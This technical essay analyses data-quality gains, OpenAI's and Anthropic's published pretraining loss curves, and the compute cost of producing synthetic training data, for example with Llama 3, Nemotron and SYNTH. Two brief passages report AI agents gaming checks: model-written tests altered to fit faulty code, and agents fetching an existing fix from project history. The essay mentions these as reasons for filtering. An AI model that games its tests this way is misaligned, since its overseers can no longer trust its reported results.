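At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, meaning that a developer needs about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of progress were largely independent, since a calculation that added an effect for the corpus to an effect for the recipe accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years.

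The corpora changed in that time. OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A 2025 corpus such as UltraFineWeb starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps pages that a small trained classifier predicts will improve a model's performance.

The experiment is mainly evidence about data quality. A model with the Chinchilla proportions trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP has about 290 million parameters and sees about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText already contained. The larger size of the later corpora could therefore hardly matter in such a run, except by giving the filters more text to choose from.

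Meta's largest Llama 3 run used nearly four million times as much compute, and there are good reasons to expect a different split at that scale. Small models have little capacity, as Patel and Han pointed out, so they gain most from careful selection, while larger ones can also benefit from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves a large model short of text, and training on the same text dozens of times works worse than training on a larger corpus of lower average quality. Meta's test with mathematics problems fits this account: well-chosen material helped its 8B model but made a negligible difference to the 405B.

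Model improvements probably matter more at scale. Much of the work on architectures made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that barely shows up in small experiments. Some techniques also save more compute as runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The 12.0 and 3.7 are results for small models, so the gap between them may narrow or reverse in large ones.

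The result is also limited to easy multiple-choice questions and public corpora. Scores on such questions are weak evidence of performance on long programming tasks or difficult mathematics, and leading developers' private corpora may have improved faster or slower than the public ones.

The 12-fold gain also does not measure the value of synthetic data. Patel and Han describe improvements from broader scrapes, better extraction of text from web pages, and better filtering, all of which rely on existing text. Recent scrapes inevitably contain some model-written pages, but nobody generated those for training. Patel and Han said that they had not investigated whether synthetic data can extend a corpus without harming the model. They considered the question crucial because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only to a limited extent, and progress from data would stall if generated text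 could not add to that stock.

### The published loss curves

Evidence from the largest models arrived in late 2026, when two companies disclosed figures that they had kept secret. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this loss, also called log-perplexity, as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on.

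In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

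Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the loss of Anthropic's models and set out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper that advised developers to put most new compute into model size. A Chinese trade-press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a drop of 0.034 in almost two years. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model in November, a drop of 0.025 in seven months. METR judged that the fall in loss at Anthropic had also sped up in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only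 the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Loss covers pretraining alone, and the OpenAI models show how much it leaves out. The table sets their loss beside their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
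| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to raise the index by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on the index. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

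The break in early 2026 also does not appear in the capability indices. In a research note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use long answers. Getting better at this would raise benchmark scores even if the loss stayed the same, and the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed before 2026.

Some of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the curve would understate OpenAI's progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later change. The sample of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted that.

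### What lowered the loss

Commentators have given different explanations for the fall in loss. The curves can't show which is right, because both companies plotted loss against date rather than tokens, parameters or compute. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth in capabilities, and reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Algorithmic progress can include better data as well as better architectures, since both yield more capability per FLOP. According to 机器之心, he mentions synthetic data only as one of the things developers still use large amounts of compute for, along with experiments and reinforcement learning.

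For OpenAI, a simpler explanation is that the company caught up after a pause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied both the research it had accumulated over those years and the extra compute it had since acquired. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model it pretrained around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz likewise attributes the one clear earlier improvement, GPT-4.5, to the model's larger size.

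Under the Chinchilla law, greater scale could account for a fall of this size. With the refitted constants, using ten times the compute, divided well between parameters and tokens, removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If half of GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 were floor, reaching the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model would take about 15 times the compute, assuming no improvement in data or algorithms. The true floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, and a lower floor would reduce the multiple.

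Data could also have contributed in a way specific to this test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some pretraining gains to come from unglamorous choices such as how much code to include in the training data. Because OpenAI measured the loss on code, training on a larger share of code would lower it even if the model became no better at predicting other text. Raschka also asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from compute.

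## How model inference is turned into training data

All methods of making synthetic data have the same basic form. A model called the generator reads some material and writes text, the developer discards part of the output, and another model, the student, trains on the rest. The acceptance rate is the share of the output that the developer keeps.

If a generator with N active parameters reads r tokens for every token it writes, and its acceptance rate is a, each token that reaches the student takes about 2N · (1 + r)/a FLOP. For example, if the generator reads two tokens for each one it writes and the checks reject half its output, it processes six tokens per token kept.

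### Rephrasing web text

The simplest method is to give the generator an existing page and ask for the same information in another form. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026), includes an example about Californian electricity. The original sentence gives the state's output for 2019 and the share supplied by solar power, nearly a fifth. The rephrased version keeps these facts but changes the wording and order.

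Nvidia used this method for Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. According to Tramel, a 12-billion-parameter model generated 1.9 trillion of them, or 30 per cent. Nvidia sorts web pages into quality groups before rephrasing any. The data mixture in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) contains rephrased pages from the two best groups and none from the next group down. Nvidia therefore discards most rejected pages before generation, when it has spent almost no compute on them.

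*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) later added 2.5 trillion English tokens to the corpus, a mixture of newly collected pages, rephrased pages and translations into English. For the largest model of that generation, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that web text made up 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38 per cent of the last 5 trillion, or about 9 trillion tokens in total. This total includes both filtered human pages and rephrased ones, so it is only an upper limit on the rephrased part.

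The generator usually processes more tokens than it generates. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to turn web pages into Wikipedia-style articles of at most 1,024 tokens. The pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the articles 708, so the model processed about 1.8 input tokens per output token, not counting the instructions. Changing the length limit or requesting summaries would change this ratio.

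Developers can also rephrase the same page several times in different styles. Tramel reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot tested this for its Kimi K2 model, using ten rephrasings once each worked at least as well as using one rephrasing ten times. Generating ten versions takes ten times as much compute as generating one, although the number of tokens read per token written stays the same.

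Small generators are enough for this work. In experiments that Tramel cites from *BeyondWeb*, text from a 3-billion-parameter generator was statistically indistinguishable in value from text from an 8-billion-parameter one. He attributes this to the generator only having to reformat facts already on the page, which is much easier than working them out.

The largest well-documented case is Trinity Large, an open model that the American company Arcee AI released in 2026. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for it, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. The prompts turned pages into questions and answers, gave them a more instructive tone or packed the information more densely. The whole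 mixture held 20 trillion tokens, of which Arcee used 17 trillion. If the mixture included all the generated text, it was more than 40 per cent synthetic.

Translation is similar to rephrasing. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia translates whole English documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens into twelve Indian languages. Nvidia checks each translation, has the model rewrite those that fail, and discards any that fail a second check. People review samples, mainly to improve the prompts. For a set of safety conversations in six other languages, Nvidia used a 4-billion-parameter translation model, then translated the results back into English and compared them with the originals. It dropped the 10 to 15 per cent whose meaning had changed too much.

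### Writing new text from seeds

Rephrasing a page only restates what it contains, so to get material that is rare on the web, developers have a model write new text from a seed, such as a topic, a fact or a short passage.

Microsoft made the first serious attempt with its Phi models. By Tramel's account, Phi-1 (2023), with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-like material written by a model. Phi-4 (2024), with 14 billion parameters, used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, 40 per cent of its data. Tramel doubts that the approach can reach the trillions of tokens that frontier models need, because nobody can list everything a model ought to know. After its first attempts, Microsoft went back to mixing in web text.

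SYNTH, the corpus behind *It's All Training*, shows how a developer can draw a large amount of varied text from a small number of seeds. Its makers, at the French company Pleias, started from 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital and added specialised ones in law, medicine and chemistry. They split the 10,000 most important articles into all their sections and used only the introduction of most others. The seeds came to about 80 million tokens, which two fine-tuned models then expanded:

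- **The query model**, built on Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, reads a seed and writes a question about it. It does this 100 times per seed.
- **The reasoning model** reads the question, the seed and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It writes a chain of reasoning and an answer.

Pleias found that one large model kept producing similar questions even when its instructions were rotated. To vary the questions, Pleias drew six properties of each one at random, including its difficulty, its style and the kind of person asking. A fifth of the target answers are refusals, corrections or hedges, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

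These steps imply that the models read few tokens for each token in the corpus. If the second passage is about as long as the seed, the two models together read three times the seed's length per question. Across 100 questions, they read 24 billion tokens for the 80 billion in the corpus, or 0.3 per corpus token. The true figure is higher, because some tasks supply up to ten retrieved passages.

The training data for Nvidia's recent models includes several sets of this kind. For one of them, Nvidia extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, then wrote up to five problems for every combination of up to four concepts. There are about 2.8 million such combinations, so this produced roughly 14 million problems. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, wrote about 23 million solutions. Nvidia discarded those that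 used unauthorised software libraries or were not valid Python, leaving 15 million, or about 65 per cent. These checks did not test whether the code solved the problem. Because the concepts came from HumanEval, a student model's score on that benchmark is weak evidence of general programming ability.

Seeds matter even when a model can generate data without them. When Nvidia used prompts as bare as "Write a function", it got many duplicates. It removed them by having a model give each problem a title of five to eight words and then comparing the titles. The final set had only 0.2 billion tokens.

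### Sampling answers and keeping the ones that pass

Developers who can check a model's answers can generate many and keep the good ones. Meta relied heavily on this method in post-training Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the steps in unusual detail.

In the general procedure, called rejection sampling, a human annotator writes a prompt and the latest version of Llama 3 generates 10 to 30 answers. A reward model that Meta trained on human preferences selects the best one. Meta discards the rest, so the acceptance rate is between 3 and 10 per cent.

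On average, an example in Meta's post-training data had about 536 tokens of preceding conversation and a final answer of 310 tokens. Meta's software processes each prompt once and reuses the stored result for all the candidate answers, so the generator processes about 1.7 input tokens for each token kept. The reward model has to process every candidate. If it also processes each prompt only once, the two models together process 13 to 33 input tokens, and the generator generates 10 to 30 tokens, for each token Meta keeps.

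#### Code

Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming. At the average length of its code examples, 753 tokens, they would amount to about 2 billion tokens, a tiny amount beside the 15.6 trillion of pretraining. About a million came from a process built on running the code:

1. Llama 3 reads a random snippet of existing code and writes a programming problem inspired by it.
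2. It writes a solution, with comments explaining its reasoning.
3. Ordinary software checks the solution for syntax errors and similar faults.
4. Llama 3 writes tests for the solution, and Meta runs both in an isolated environment.
5. If anything fails, Llama 3 receives the error messages and revises its work. Meta keeps only conversations that end by passing every check.

About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first and right after revision. Meta tested and revised the code because training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output did not help and sometimes made it worse. Running the code adds information that the model did not have when it wrote the solution. The tests are imperfect because the model writes them itself and may change them to suit a faulty solution, and Meta describes the method as an approximation of correctness.

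Running a program is a poor way to check an explanation of it, so Meta used a method called backtranslation for explanations and documentation. Llama 3 explained a piece of code, wrote new code from the explanation alone, and then rated how closely the new code matched the original. Meta kept the highest-scoring explanations and produced about 1.2 million conversations this way. It also had the model translate programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, and checked the results by compiling and running them.

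#### Mathematics

The main shortages in mathematics were of problems and worked solutions. Meta converted mathematical text from its pretraining corpus into questions and answers, and asked people to write problems for skills the model was weak in. Llama 3 then produced several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those that reached the right answer.

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Meta also trained reward models to score each step and removed solutions with bad steps. For harder problems it used tree search, in which the model explores several next steps and the search uses the step scores to choose which to continue. This takes far more inference per solution kept than sampling complete answers, though Meta does not report how much more.

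#### Long documents

People rarely have time to read a very long document and write good questions about it, so Meta made nearly all its long-context examples with earlier versions of Llama 3. It split documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens, and the earlier model wrote a question and answer about a randomly chosen chunk. The model being trained then received the whole document and had to find the relevant part itself. For summaries, the earlier model summarised each chunk and then summarised the summaries. For code, Meta deleted a file that at least five others depended on and asked the model to identify those files and write the missing one.

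Long-context examples averaged about 37,400 tokens of context and 740 of answer, so a model summarising a document reads roughly 50 tokens for each one it writes. Meta needed few such examples, which made up just 0.1 per cent of its best training mixture.

#### The same method in 2026

Nvidia used the method on a larger scale for Nemotron 3 Ultra, mostly generating the data with other companies' open models. GPT-OSS-120B generated the 3.5 million competitive programming solutions in the final set, and two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million mathematics solutions. For programs that run on its own chips, Nvidia compiled each candidate, tested its numerical results, timed it and kept the fastest correct one.

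The Nemotron 3 Ultra training schedule implies that the model processed about 70 billion tokens in this stage, including prompts, documents and any repeats. Models wrote most of the answers. That is 35 times Meta's 2 billion tokens for code, but only 0.35 per cent of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion pretraining tokens.

### Recording agents at work

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or searching the web, and uses each result to decide what to do next. Little human text records such work step by step. A developer can create these records, called trajectories, by giving a strong model a task in a simulated or isolated environment and saving everything that happens.

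To make training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on programming, data processing and scientific computing tasks in a live command-line terminal, which produced about 370,000 conversations. For customer-service-style tasks, models also simulated the user and the tools. Nvidia made multi-step search questions by linking four to eight facts in Wikidata, a public database, and asking a question whose answer is at the end of the chain. Its vendors supplied harder questions that need 50 to 100 searches.

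Completing the task is not enough for a trajectory to be useful, because the student will copy the bad habits as well. When agents fixed faults in real software projects, Nvidia rejected any trajectory that:

- did not end with a valid submission
- used commands that could fetch the existing fix from the project's history
- alternated between editing and testing without making progress
- spent most of its steps reading and hardly edited anything
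- changed the code but never ran a test

Licence restrictions can remove more data than quality checks do. Nvidia started with a public set of 97,000 search trajectories, which GPT-OSS-120B had produced using an offline copy of 15 million web pages. It kept about 21,700 whose sources were cleared for commercial use.

Agents read a lot because every tool result enters the conversation. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens at each step and receives 1,000 back. It reads five tokens for each token it writes, or ten for each token kept if half the trajectories pass the checks. This assumes the software stores its intermediate results. Otherwise the model would reprocess the whole conversation at each step, and the reading would grow with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning uses similar recorded attempts, called rollouts, but scores them and trains on them as it goes.

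### Models as graders

The same models that generate data also grade it. A grader reads a complete text and outputs very little, often just a number. If it accepts one text in four, it reads four tokens for every token kept.

Meta graded its post-training data with a reward model and with Llama 3. It counted the top quarter of the reward model's scores as high quality, and had Llama 3 rate each example on a short scale for qualities such as accuracy and tone. Their ratings often differed, so Meta kept examples that either one had marked as high quality. It also had the models estimate how difficult each example was. To remove near-duplicates, Meta went through each cluster of similar examples from the best and hardest down, and kept an example only if it was different enough from those already kept.

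Grading synthetic answers too strictly can make the resulting model worse. Meta at first kept only programming answers that a model had judged both correct and well written, and benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed too many difficult problems, for which good answers are rare. To fix this, Meta revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

Nvidia built a set of 3.5 million multiple-choice questions, about 1.6 billion tokens, for Nemotron 3 Super. Qwen3-235B wrote the questions, DeepSeek-V3 answered each one several times, and Nvidia kept the answers that matched the majority. This removes occasional errors but not mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 makes consistently.

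Grading a whole web crawl is practical only with a very small model, so Meta trained a small classifier on labels from Llama 2. Thomas Scialom said in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that Meta chose Llama 2 because it was the best model the company could legally use for the purpose. The labels also recorded each page's topic, which let Meta balance subjects such as law and chemistry in the training mixture.

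### What the frontier companies have said

Meta has been the most explicit of the large American developers about using models to produce training data. It says that models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data, and that it used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the 8B and 70B models. Training one model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. For pretraining, Meta described using models to select and label web text, and Scialom called rewriting that text an interesting research direction.

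Scialom was enthusiastic about synthetic data but sceptical of a model built only to generate it, because he expected the best general model to be the best generator too. He did see a case for models too large for most people to run, used mainly to transfer their knowledge to smaller ones. He favoured having future models check their answers with a calculator or a search engine and train on the corrections, since these tools can supply facts missing from the models' parameters.

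OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge using synthetic data but don't say how much. For Google, Tramel quotes Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of its Gemini models, who said in November 2025 that scaling was not over and that the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any so far. Vinyals did not attribute that step to a particular kind of data. The shares of 30 to 40 per cent at Nvidia and Arcee are therefore the best available guide to how much generated text a large model's pretraining can contain, but the leading companies may use much more or much less.

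### Reading, writing and generator size

The table gives approximate figures for each method. The rows for rejection sampling, seeds and long documents follow from the averages above, and the row for agents uses the illustrative step of 200 tokens written and 1,000 read. The compute per token kept is roughly the sum of the tokens read and written, multiplied by twice the generator's active parameters. If a grader of a different size does some of the reading, its compute must be calculated separately.

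| Method | Tokens read per token kept | Tokens written per token kept | Typical generator or grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing web pages | 1.8 | 1 | 3 to 12 billion parameters |
| Translation, checked by translating back | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4 billion |
| Expanding seed articles (SYNTH) | at least 0.3 | 1 | 12 billion |
| Best of 10 to 30 answers (Llama 3) | 13 to 33, mostly by the reward model | 10 to 30 | 405 billion |
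| Summaries of long documents (Llama 3) | 50 | 1 | an earlier Llama 3 |
| Recorded agent work | 10 | 2 | 480 to 754 billion, of which 35 to 40 billion active |
| Grading, with one text in four kept | 4 | almost none | from well under 1 billion to 405 billion |

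## What generating data costs compared with training on it

Generating a token can take anywhere from less than a hundredth to more than a hundred times the compute needed to train on it. The ratio depends almost entirely on the sizes of the generator and the model being trained, how much the generator reads, and what share of its output the developer keeps.

### The ratio for one token

Let Ng be the generator's active parameters and Ns the student's. Under the counting rules, training the student on one token takes 6Ns FLOP, and the generator uses 2Ng FLOP for every token it reads or writes.

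Let k be the number of tokens processed for each token written. It includes the written token itself, the prompt and any grading, so it is never below 1. Each token a grader processes counts in proportion to the grader's size, so it counts as two if the grader has twice as many parameters as the generator.

With a as the acceptance rate, each kept token takes 2Ng · k/a FLOP to produce. Dividing this by the training compute gives the ratio:

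R = (2Ng · k/a) / 6Ns = (Ng / 3Ns) × (k / a)

R is the compute spent on making a token as a multiple of the compute spent on training on it once.

In the simplest case, the generator reads almost nothing and the student trains on all of its output, so k and a are both 1. If a generator with 405 billion parameters (405B) writes for an 8B student, R is 405/24, or about 17. If it writes for a student of its own size, R is one third. Keeping only one sample in ten multiplies both ratios by ten.

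| Generator | Student | Tokens processed per token written (k) | Acceptance rate (a) | Generation ÷ training (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | 8B | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 405B | 70B | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 405B | 405B | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 405B | 8B | 1 | 0.1 | 169 |
| 405B | 405B | 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 3B, rephrasing web pages | 8B | 2.8 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 3B, rephrasing web pages | 405B | 2.8 | 1 | 0.007 |

When k and a are both 1, generating the data takes as much compute as training on it if the generator is three times the student's size. A generator that rephrases pages processes about 2.8 tokens for each one it writes, so the two are equal when it is only slightly larger than the student. A regulator or forecaster applying the formula also has to decide whether to count the discarded text.

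Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 3 shows that R can be high even when the total compute for generating data is small. Meta's models processed between 23 and 63 tokens for each token they kept. If the reward model was as large as the generator, making each kept token for a 405B student took 8 to 21 times as much compute as one training pass over it. Even if Meta had made all its synthetic code examples, about 2 billion tokens, this way, the compute would have been at most 0.3 per cent of what it spent on pretraining the 405B model.

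### Reuse

The formula assumes that only one student trains on each token, and only once. Training m students of equal size on the same data divides R by m, and making p passes over the data divides it by p. For students of different sizes, Ns becomes the sum of their parameter counts. If a 405B model generates data for both an 8B and a 70B model, R is 405/(3 × 78), or 1.7, compared with 17 for the 8B model alone. If twenty 8B models train on the data, R falls to about 0.8.

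Reuse therefore makes large generators practical for small students. It favours companies that release families of models and also favours public datasets, since many developers can train on a corpus generated once. Repeated passes by the same student help less, because a model learns less from text it has already seen.

The student's size also affects the share of compute spent on generating data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) used a generator of about a billion parameters throughout. Generating the data took 26.7 per cent of the total compute for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2 per cent for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

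### From FLOP to money

Developers rent or buy chips by the hour, so the same number of FLOP can cost very different amounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI of how companies divide their computing budgets, convert one into the other with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

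Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is the speed of Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips in the usual number format. For pretraining, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent.

Their figures for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, are inconsistent. The main text gives 5 to 20 per cent, while the appendix describes a distribution with a 10th percentile of 1 per cent and a 90th percentile of 10 per cent. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 10 and 3 per cent, so the choice of range changes an estimated cost about threefold.

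At $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation, 10²¹ FLOP takes about 1,100 chip-hours and costs roughly $2,200. At 5 per cent, the same work takes 5,600 chip-hours and costs $11,200. R counts only FLOP, so the ratio of the two bills is

R × (utilisation in training ÷ utilisation in generation)

Generating data with a model the same size as the student takes a third as many FLOP as training the student on that data. If generation uses the chips a third as fully as training does, the two take the same amount of chip time.

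Published training runs give an idea of what share of a chip's peak speed training reaches. Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.3 million H100-hours, which is 16 per cent of peak. Smaller runs can do better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a 3B model on 500 billion tokens in 6,300 GH200-hours. The GH200's processor has about the same peak speed as the H100, so by the 6ND rule the run reached about 40 per cent of peak.

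### Why writing uses chips less fully

An H100 generating a single text uses only about a third of 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, because its arithmetic units are idle most of the time while the model's parameters load from memory. The chip has to load every parameter again for each token, since it cannot start on a token before it has the previous one. It can load about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion parameters at the usual two bytes each. It does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it loads, which comes to about 3.4 trillion FLOP a second.

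Training avoids this problem because the text already exists, so the chip can load a block of parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. Processing a prompt works the same way, which is why companies that sell access to models usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

#### Batching

The main way to raise utilisation is to generate many texts at once. If a chip generates 100 documents together, each load of the parameters produces 100 tokens, one for each document, and utilisation rises up to a hundredfold. By the figures above, a batch of about 300 would keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

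In practice, the chip falls well short of this. For each document in the batch, it has to store the intermediate results for all the earlier tokens and read them back to generate each new one. Longer documents need more memory for these results, so fewer documents fit in a batch.

Large batches are easier to use for generating training data than for running a chatbot. Chatbot users expect quick answers, which limits how long a company can hold requests back to fill a batch. Synthetic documents aren't needed within seconds, so a developer can queue millions of pages and choose the batch size that produces the most tokens per hour.

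#### Speculative decoding

A developer can also generate several tokens of a single document with one load of the parameters. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute guesses a few tokens ahead, and the generator checks all the guesses in one pass, as if it were reading a prompt. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that the generator rejects, so the quality of the text is unchanged. The generator also processes the wrong guesses, so the method uses more FLOP, but it takes less time and lowers the bill.

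The guesses can come from a much smaller model or from the text itself. When a generator rephrases a page, many names and phrases in its output already occur in the source, so software can find an earlier occurrence of the last few words and propose the words that followed it.

#### Smaller generators

Batching and speculative decoding bring utilisation closer to its limit. Using a smaller generator reduces the work itself, so R falls in proportion to the generator's size. A smaller generator also needs less memory, which leaves room for larger batches. Whether its data is as good depends on the task.

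In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this for rephrasing. The team, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, used five of Google's open Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and had each turn the same kind of web page into mathematics problems. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student model on 21 billion tokens, half generated and half ordinary web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

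The student scored 13.8 with data from the smallest generator, 15.3 with data from the 1B generator and 14.8 with data from the 27B one. Results were similar for larger students. A 6.2B student scored 16.9 with the 1B generator, 17.1 with the 12B and 16.7 with the 27B. Generators of 12 or 27 billion parameters took five to ten times as much chip time as the small ones.

The exception was a complicated prompt that requires the generator to work out a document's purpose before rewriting it. With that prompt, a 4B generator produced better data than a 1B one. These results may not carry over to generators that have to solve hard problems.

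*RePro* (2025) describes the cost of rephrasing with large models as prohibitive and trains a model specifically for rephrasing instead of relying on prompts alone.

### SYNTH

SYNTH, the corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the French company Pleias generated from Wikipedia articles, has an unusually complete account of its compute. In *It's All Training*, Pleias and its collaborators added up nearly every job they ran for the project on H100 chips, including failed and exploratory ones:

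| Work | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Generating data | 10,804 |
| Training models | 4,936 |
| Fine-tuning the generators | 195 |
| Evaluation and embeddings | 110 |

Generation took two thirds of the total hours, more than twice as many as training. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 hours, so at least 4,600 hours of generation went into development. Most disclosed figures for other corpora cover only the final run.

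The table omits paid calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the large Google model that wrote the examples on which Pleias fine-tuned its generators. The 81,264 calls produced 133 million tokens, about one for every 600 in the corpus. Even if each of those tokens had taken a hundred times the compute of a SYNTH token, they would have added only about a sixth to the compute used to generate the corpus.

Pleias estimated that generating the final corpus took 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team did not record utilisation for every job, so it assumed 20 per cent over 6,145 hours. Under the counting rules, a 12B generator that reads at least 0.3 tokens for each one it writes needs about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to write 80 billion tokens, which implies about 11 per cent utilisation. Some of SYNTH's tasks involved much more reading, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

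The corpus also allows a check on the ratio R. Pleias's main model has 594 million parameters and trained on 158 billion tokens, about two passes over the corpus. The formula gives (12 / 1.78) × 1.3, or 8.8, for one pass and 4.4 for two. Generating the corpus took 7.3 times as many chip-hours as training the model, which took 843. Extra reading and lower utilisation during generation can both explain why the measured ratio is higher than 4.4.

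Pleias trained four models on the corpus and counted a quarter of the compute used to produce it, or 1,536 hours, toward each model's total. Including that share, the 594-million-parameter model took 2,379 hours.

For comparison, the team trained two models with the same design and number of training steps on human text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Unlike the SYNTH model, neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the team had also trained it on example conversations.

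| Training data | H100-hours, including a share of generation | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2,379 | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| English Wikipedia | about 945 | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | about 1,019 | 25.1 | 13.5 |

Only the training compute is equal in this comparison, which Pleias describes as one at equal compute. With generation included, the SYNTH model took about two and a half times as many chip-hours as the Wikipedia model, or more than seven times as many if generation of the whole corpus is counted. The Wikipedia model was also a weak baseline, because it had trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times. Still, on most of the multiple-choice tests, both models trained on human text scored near 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give, and a few more hours on the same text would probably not have closed a 16-point gap.

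A stronger comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same size. It scored 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH model on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on the open-ended ones. It had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes some 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 26 times the compute of generating all of SYNTH and training the SYNTH model on it. The two models also differ in design and post-training, so the factor of 26 is only a rough guide to how much compute the generated text saved.

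Models trained on SYNTH learn mainly what is in its seed articles. Pleias asked the largest of them, a mixture-of-experts model with about a billion active parameters, about 600 subjects from outside the seeds. It declined to answer for 67 per cent of them, and when it did answer, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82 per cent for subjects in the seeds. A model trained on SYNTH needs little training compute for its scores because the corpus covers a limited range of knowledge.

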